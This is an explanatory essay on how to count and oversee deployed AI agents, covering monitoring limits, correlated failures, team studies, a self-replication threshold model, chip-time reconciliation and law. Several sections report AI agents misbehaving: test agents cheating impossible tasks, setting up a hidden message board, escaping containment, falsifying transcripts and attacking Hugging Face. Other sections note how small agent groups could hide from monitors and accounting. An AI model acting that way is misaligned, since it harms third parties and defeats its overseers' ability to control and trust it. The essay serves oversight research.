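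Most reviewers are currently the agents' own users. Anthropic found that 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That interpretation seems right for someone running one agent, but watching ten agents is much harder.

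Permission requests may not be much of a safeguard either. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of them. That could be because nearly all the requests are harmless or because people have stopped reading them.

AI can do much of this work instead. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies have separate models read transcripts of their internal agents' work and pass suspicious ones to people. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of transcripts from its own coding agents in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

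That is at most about one alert per 10,000 transcripts. If sessions last 16 minutes, as they seem to on OpenRouter, 100,000 running agents would complete 9 million sessions a day. At one alert per 10,000 sessions, there would be 900 alerts a day. If each took an hour to investigate, about 160 reviewers could handle them.

Other systems check an action before it happens. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has an AI reviewer that blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and explains why to the agent, which can often then find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Anthropic says its own version is meant to stop actions like those of an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" of some code and tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the ones on his own machine.

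So the need for human reviewers is a weaker argument than it first appears, but AI monitoring has limits. OpenAI's system reads transcripts after the agent has acted, so it can't stop an agent from deleting a database. Nobody knows how much the system misses. OpenAI says it caught everything that employees reported separately, but employees probably notice only the obvious cases. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, drew on examples withheld from the public and concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

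Misses also increase with activity, even if the number of reviewers keeps up. Suppose one session in a million involves serious sabotage and the monitor catches 90% of these. With 9 million sessions a day, it would catch about eight and miss about one. With ten times as many agents, it would miss about nine a day, and the reviewers would have ten times as many false alarms to check.

But an overseer doesn't need the number of running agents for any of this. The amount of review work depends on the number of actions, and the number of misses depends on the number of sessions. A company can count actions and sessions from its logs.

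### When instances of one model fail alike

Because instances of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, a thousand of them might all make the same mistake on the same day, which would rarely happen with a thousand employees.

Suppose each of 100,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake on a given day, so that the average is 100 mistakes a day. If *p* is that chance and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, the standard deviation of the daily number is

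√(*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ])

Suppose 100,000 agents make an average of 100 mistakes a day in total. If their mistakes are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 10, and a day with more than 130 mistakes would be very rare. A correlation of just 0.01 between agents raises the standard deviation to 316. The average is still 100, but most days have fewer mistakes than that and a few have far more. Relative to its average, the total then varies about as much as it would with 100 independent agents.

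Published evidence suggests that agents are this uniform, at least in some ways. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products in their index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to split between two options, A and B. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested A and at least two requested B.

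In the experiment, the nine agents in each group saw either the same random number or different ones. For one model, the total choosing A hardly changed, at 158 of 216 agents compared with 160. But with different numbers, choices varied more within each group, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. Identical agents with identical information had tended to make the same choice, and a difference as trivial as a random number was enough to make their choices vary.

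Running many agents also exposes faults that testing would not find. If a fault appears once in 10 million sessions, a company that tests 100,000 sessions before release has a 1% chance of seeing it. With 100,000 agents running, it will appear almost every day. A monitor built on the same model might overlook the mistake for the same reason the agent made it.

The total number of agents is still a poor measure of this risk. Ten million agents split evenly among ten unrelated models could be safer than 2 million running on one, since a fault in one of the ten models would affect at most a million agents. An overseer would learn more from the largest number of agents running on any one version of a model, and from how quickly the company could replace that version. Running every agent on the same model also has an advantage, because correcting that model corrects every agent.

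### Do agents behave worse in groups?

If agents in teams take less care than agents working alone, a rise in the number of agents could make each one riskier. Two studies from late 2026 tested this with different kinds of teams.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. All nine used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could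 not meet both goals.

Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was around 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so the results don't show that better models make worse teams.

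Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders in charge of one module often never ran the finished program on real data. Teams that did find harm to patients were less likely to fix the program, and their members sometimes treated the problem as somebody else's job.

To test this explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked much less well for the news recommender, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

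Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This raised teams' scores on the sepsis task by 32 points, enough to match single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues also found gaps in teams of 11 and 12 agents writing consulting proposals, mainly with Opus 4.1, and a similar remedy worked there.

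They tested only Claude models and chose tasks on which earlier research had found a gap, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. They also never varied the size of the programming teams.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) varied the number of agents. In 77 scenarios, they compared a single coordinator acting for everybody with a team of agents that each served a different person but shared something, such as a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

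The coordinator usually did better than the teams. In a scenario where researchers shared a computing budget, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other and 7% for teams that couldn't. The share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

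In the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. When the medical facts arrived over several calls, the team handled 70% of cases successfully and the coordinator handled 85%. In 80% of the cases the team got wrong, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

Paliskara and colleagues fixed many of these problems without changing the number of agents. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders and bookings, they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the Opus 5 episodes that had failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

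Both studies therefore give more support to asking how agents work together than to counting them. Nine agents with a safety lead can behave much like a single agent, but without a lead they can do much worse. Most of the world's 5 million agents have nothing to do with each other. A safety team might reasonably want to know how many share a codebase or budget, and whether any of those agents is responsible for the whole group. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to appoint a leader when agents belonging to different people happen to meet.

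### Whether a population could start to grow

Crawley and Tanaka suggest that the number of agents could have a more abrupt effect. In their model of misaligned agents that try to set up more agents, a small population would shrink, while a larger population of the same agents would grow.

The model uses an idea from ecology, that animals that help each other may die out if too few remain. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

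Let *N* be the number of active systems, which Crawley and Tanaka call units, and let τ be the average time that one attempt to add units takes. A successful attempt adds κ new units for each existing one. During the same time, the population loses a fraction μ of its units, for example because they run out of computing budget or somebody shuts them down. If each unit makes its own attempt and succeeds with probability *q*, then

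τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The left side is the change in the population over one attempt. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the population grows only if 0.5*q* is more than 0.1, so *q* has to be above 0.2. If *q* is 0.1, the population shrinks by 5% in each interval whether it has ten units or 10,000, so there is no critical size without cooperation.

Now suppose all the units work together on one attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*):

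τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

The critical probability is still μ/κ = 0.2, but *p* now depends on *N* because a larger group of agents can explore more possibilities and share what it finds. Adding agents can therefore raise *p* above 0.2 even if no individual agent becomes more capable.

To calculate where this happens, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of options. The cost of searching rises exponentially with depth, so extra units help less and less. If a test population of *N*₀ units succeeds with probability *p*₀, a population of *N* succeeds with probability

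*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where β measures how much the units gain from cooperating. In their example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035, so doubling the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. With κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Units | Chance of success | Change in one interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −0.8 |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2 |
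| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +11 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +408 |

The model predicts growth above about 463 units, but a company that tested only 16 would see the population decline and might conclude that the model was safe at any size.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and don't claim that it precisely predicts real populations. It can't show whether any current population is near a threshold, or whether real agents have one. It assumes that the resources for new units never become scarce, that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones, that the mixture of agents stays the same, and that agents can divide up the search without interfering with each other. The evidence for the shape of *p*(*N*) comes from tasks such as mathematics and reproducing software, and none of it measures success at adding agents.

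The threshold is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. Doubling β from 0.035 to 0.07 would lower the critical population to 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Wang and colleagues' experiments cast further doubt on the formula, because their teams' scores fell between 64 and 100 agents, whereas the formula always rises with *N*.

Losses have an even larger effect. If overseers shut units down faster, raising μ from 0.1 to 0.2, the critical probability would double to 0.4 and the critical population would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million. If μ were as high as κ, a population of any size would be unable to grow. Taken at face value, the model is therefore a better argument for shutting down misaligned agents quickly than for limiting the number of agents in general. *N* is the number of misaligned units working together, so it excludes the millions of agents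 fixing code and answering emails.

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which a company would gradually enlarge its agent populations in a controlled environment, measure how success changes with size, estimate the critical population and keep its deployments below it. The company would have to repeat this for each new model, since more capable agents would have a lower critical population. They point out that OpenAI's published tests of groups on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, far fewer than the 10,000 or so it used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

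This is a sensible precaution even if the equation is wrong, because a company shouldn't have to guess how agents behave in numbers between 16 and 10,000. But the estimated threshold is so sensitive to β that small tests can't reliably locate it, so the plan would have to include the large tests despite their cost.

### Permissions, capability and autonomy

An overseer could get closer to the real risk by adding up the expected harm from different kinds of agent. If there are *n*₁ agents of one kind, each with an expected harm of *h*₁ an hour, and so on for the other kinds, the total is

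*H* = *n*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*h*₂ + …

A million agents that can only read documents, each with an expected harm of a tenth of a cent an hour, would together have an expected harm of $1,000 an hour. A thousand agents that can make payments, each with an expected harm of $20 an hour, would add $20,000. The agents that can make payments would be 0.1% of the total but account for 95% of the expected harm. Nobody can measure expected harm per agent with much confidence, but it surely varies more from one agent to another than the number of agents does from one month to the next.

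METR puts little weight on the number of agents when it assesses AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by their means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards). In October, Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. A sufficiently capable new model would remove that reason, even if Anthropic ran no more agents than before.

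How long an agent works alone is another possible measure of risk. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Each action may be harmless, but thousands of carefully chosen ones might add up to something that no developer checked. Under Osogami's proposal, regulators could raise the limit one action at a time, allowing *T* actions if experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 have very low risk.

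An advantage of the rule is that an agent's actions are easy to record, whereas its effects on the world often aren't. But a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can be dangerous, and an agent could take a million harmless ones. In Anthropic's data, more autonomous agents weren't always riskier. On scales from 1 to 10, agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

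The number of agents still matters in the formula, because *n* multiplies the harm from each kind of agent. The useful number is how many agents have a particular permission, such as access to patient records or to the code that trains the next model. A company could probably count these agents more easily than all its agents, since it has to grant the permissions.

### What the law counts

A legal threshold based on the number of agents would be easy to avoid. Suppose a law applied to any company running more than 10,000 agents. A company with 12,000 could arrange them as 1,000 main agents with 11 subagents each and report only the main agents. If the law counted subagents too, the company could run 6,000 agents at twice the speed. Neither change would make anyone safer, and the first could make the agents harder to oversee.

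Current laws use training compute and developer revenue instead of the number of agents. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

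Training compute is harder to relabel than a group of agents, but it can also be a poor guide to risk. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. The law would still cover Anthropic if any one of its models had passed the threshold. Osogami objects that training compute doesn't reflect the abilities an agent gains by reasoning for longer while it runs. He doesn't think regulators should simply measure the compute used during a run instead, partly because several agents can share a task or reuse each other's results. This makes it unclear where one run ends and another begins, which is also a problem for counting agents.

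The EU law comes closest to the alternatives. The European Commission can also place a model in the more strictly regulated group using criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can access and its number of registered users. The annex presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it, and each business counts once however many agents it runs.

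## Finding agents an AI company has not accounted for

None of these laws would reveal how many agents an AI company runs internally on its own models. This use, called internal deployment, can include models the company has not released. Outsiders see no API traffic from these agents and may not know that an unreleased model exists.

An agent can be unaccounted for in several ways. Managers may have approved it without telling anyone outside the company. Staff may have started an approved job that grew far beyond what managers intended. An intruder or another agent may have started it without approval from anyone at the company. A regulator can learn about the first kind by asking the company, provided it answers honestly. In the other two cases, the company itself may not know.

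### Internal use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on the company's own use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked.

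Since 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours, OpenAI had about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. The number is probably much higher now. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that spending was doubling about monthly. If running time has grown at that rate since August, there are now more than ten agents per researcher. Some of the growth in spending may come from more expensive models, in which case the number of agents has grown less.

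OpenAI says its measurements cover most but not all coding-agent use, because its researchers' tools change so quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that its coding agent, Codex, produces 99.8% of the output tokens generated within the company each week. That figure presumably covers the tools employees use, not training and evaluation runs, which also involve large numbers of agents, so Codex's logs alone may not be enough to count every agent.

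### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI staff heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems. They put an unreleased model to work on all the problems still open. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. One group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved Navier–Stokes included roughly 10,000 concurrent agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

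OpenAI's managers had approved this work, but the public learned of it only on September 8, three days after the agents had finished.

The figures also help check some earlier assumptions. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours, or 410,000 a second. If 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each averaged 41 tokens a second, compared with the 30 assumed in the world estimate. At $0.50 to $2.65 an hour, their 880,000 agent-hours would cost $440,000 to $2.3 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is near or above the top of the range, as one might expect for a model more capable than any on sale.

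### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. Some had impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them set up a message board inside a software service that all the agents could reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been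 trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first such message to May 12, during a training run. An internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not realize that agents had been using the service to communicate, so OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing.

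NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

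OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on models it intended to release. It already had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had not been running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

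OpenAI's investigation found more cases of agents escaping their test environments. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, states that no agents left OpenAI's network.

A correct count of agents would not have exposed the cooperation between them, which nobody had approved. OpenAI had launched the tests itself, so its records would presumably have explained the chips the tests used. Crawley and Tanaka count an existing agent that joins a population as a new member. By that definition, the population on the message board grew from one agent to about 1,200 in five days without using any additional chips.

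### Comparing chip time with job records

Agents that nobody approved may have no entry in a company's job records, but they still use chips. A company can look for them by reconciliation, which means subtracting the chip time its records explain from the chip time its meters show:

*U* = *M* − *J*

*M* is the metered chip-hours, *J* is the chip-hours of all recorded jobs, and *U* is the remainder, which needs an explanation. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

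Suppose a company's meters show 22 million chip-hours in a day and its recorded jobs add up to 21.8 million. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours equal about 8,300 chips running all day. Most of that probably has an ordinary explanation, such as a crashed job that didn't release its chips, engineers testing new racks, or two systems that recorded different end times for the same job.

Reconciling each cluster of chips separately helps to find unaccounted-for agents. In a fleet of a million chips divided into clusters of 1,000, a group of agents using 174 chips takes up 0.017% of the fleet. If all those chips are in one cluster, the agents take up 17% of it, which should be obvious. They would be much harder to find if they were spread over many clusters.

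Agents could also avoid leaving any remainder by using a model that the company is already serving to its staff. The meters would show busy chips, but the records would attribute that use to an approved service. To find these agents, the company would have to compare the tokens it served with the tokens it can assign to a named person or project. A server can count tokens exactly, and 10,000 agents writing 30 tokens a second each would produce 26 billion output tokens a day.

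The comparison is reliable only if the records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, although only on a small scale. The meter should therefore be somewhere the agents can't alter it. The cloud companies that own the chips could supply *M* independently.

Agents running on somebody else's hardware would leave no remainder at all, even if they were using the company's own model.

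### How many agents an error can hide

Reconciliation can't reveal a group of agents smaller than the error in the records. If a fleet has *H* chips, the records are wrong by a fraction *e*, and each chip can serve *a* agents, the number that could go unnoticed is

*N* = *e* × *H* × *a*

At 57.5 agents per chip, 10,000 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro fit on about 174 GB300s. If a company has a million GB300s, a 1% error in its records of chip time is equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough to run 575,000 of these agents. To notice 10,000 unaccounted-for agents from the fleet's total chip time alone, the company would need records accurate to 0.017%, or about 15 seconds per chip per day.

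Agents on a frontier model are easier to find because they need more hardware. Stewart's totals for Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro imply between 0.9 and 1.8 Fable 5 agents per chip, so 10,000 agents would need 5,500 to 11,000 chips. That is 0.55% to 1.1% of the fleet, about the size of a 1% error.

| Error in a million-chip fleet | Chips | DeepSeek V4 Pro agents hidden | Claude Fable 5 agents hidden |
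|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017% | 174 | 10,000 | 160–320 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 575,000 | 9,000–18,000 |
| 6% | 60,000 | 3.5 million | 54,000–110,000 |
| 40% | 400,000 | 23 million | 360,000–730,000 |

Larsen and Dean expect an error of 6% from strong auditing. An error of 40% would not be unusual when estimating a data centre's power from satellite images.

Outsiders are therefore far from being able to detect 10,000 agents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes many of its estimates for individual developers as "substantially uncertain". Estimates like these could reveal a large undeclared data centre, or show that a company would need more chips than it could have for its claims about its agents to be true. But they can't show what a given thousand chips did on a particular day. At Fable 5's rate, the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed only about 390 to 770 chips.

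Averaging over time hides even more. The Navier–Stokes effort lasted 88 hours, about 12% of a month. If it used 5,500 to 11,000 chips, a monthly report would show an average increase of only 660 to 1,300 chips. Only the company and its cloud hosts can keep hourly records for each cluster, so any serious search for unapproved agents has to start with those records.

### Telling a runaway job from a busy week

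Even with good records, a company would get many false alarms. An alarm set at ten times the median researcher's spending would flag more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers every day, because the 90th percentile is almost 12 times the median. One very active person can use far more than that. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer, Peter Steinberger, who had 100 agents working on an open-source project for 30 days. The work cost $300,000 to $1.3 million, depending on the agents' speed. That is $10,000 to $43,000 a day, at least 17 times the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending in August.

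Unapproved groups of agents are presumably much rarer than approved ones. If a company ran one approved burst of 10,000 agents every week and had one unapproved burst in five years, an alarm that went off at every burst would be false 260 times out of 261.

The total can also stay nearly flat while chips shift from one class of model to another. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to models of that class for one kind of training work fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the fall, which means the total fell by only about 2%.

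Growth rates are not much better for finding unapproved agents. OpenAI's approved internal use is growing much faster than the world's AI computing capacity, which doubles about every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). An unapproved group of agents that doubled every month would not stand out from approved use. The share of the company's chips running internal agents is more useful, because a sustained rise shows that these agents are using more of the company's resources. But approved work can raise that share too.

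The number of agents without a named owner would be more useful than the total. It should stay close to zero however fast the company grows, so a rise from 5 to 500 would stand out even among 100,000 agents. For this to work, each session's record would have to name the person responsible, and subagents would have to inherit that name from the agent that started them. Some agents would still lose their owners for innocent reasons, such as an employee leaving, but staff could investigate a few cases a day.

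This measure would probably have missed the Hugging Face incident, because those agents belonged to approved tests. A company could also count agents that exchange unauthorized messages with agents from other jobs. In July, that count would have risen from zero to more than 50 within a few hours.

### Who could check

The laws now in force or about to take effect partly cover internal use, but they don't require companies to count agents or reconcile chip time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. It also gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, whose amended text largely follows California's law, will give developers 72 hours.

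The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for companies to describe how they use a model, including to develop and evaluate other models. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research, so the Commission may not be able to demand the records it would need.

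Some outsiders already work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI announced agreements in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. To check for missing agents, any of these assessors would need the job records and the cloud companies' meter readings as well as transcripts of what agents did.

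The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how far that access might extend. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they had no mandate to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. It withheld some numbers and part of one agent's name to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted.

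A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents, required by law if companies don't offer it. METR also wants more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at major developers. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and study their training data. But Wijk and colleagues admit they worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and say this influenced how they handled edits and redactions.

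Companies also object to the burden. OpenAI says its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed its research, and its largest planned training run of the kind affected was still on hold in late August. Reconciliation should be much less burdensome, since cloud companies can already measure chip use and developers need job records to manage their clusters. Most of the extra work would be matching the two and finding someone to explain the differences.

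A company could reasonably want to keep a full breakdown of its chip time confidential, because rivals could use it to work out how large its training runs are. An assessor could see the full records and publish only the percentage of chip time that is unexplained and the number of agents without an owner.
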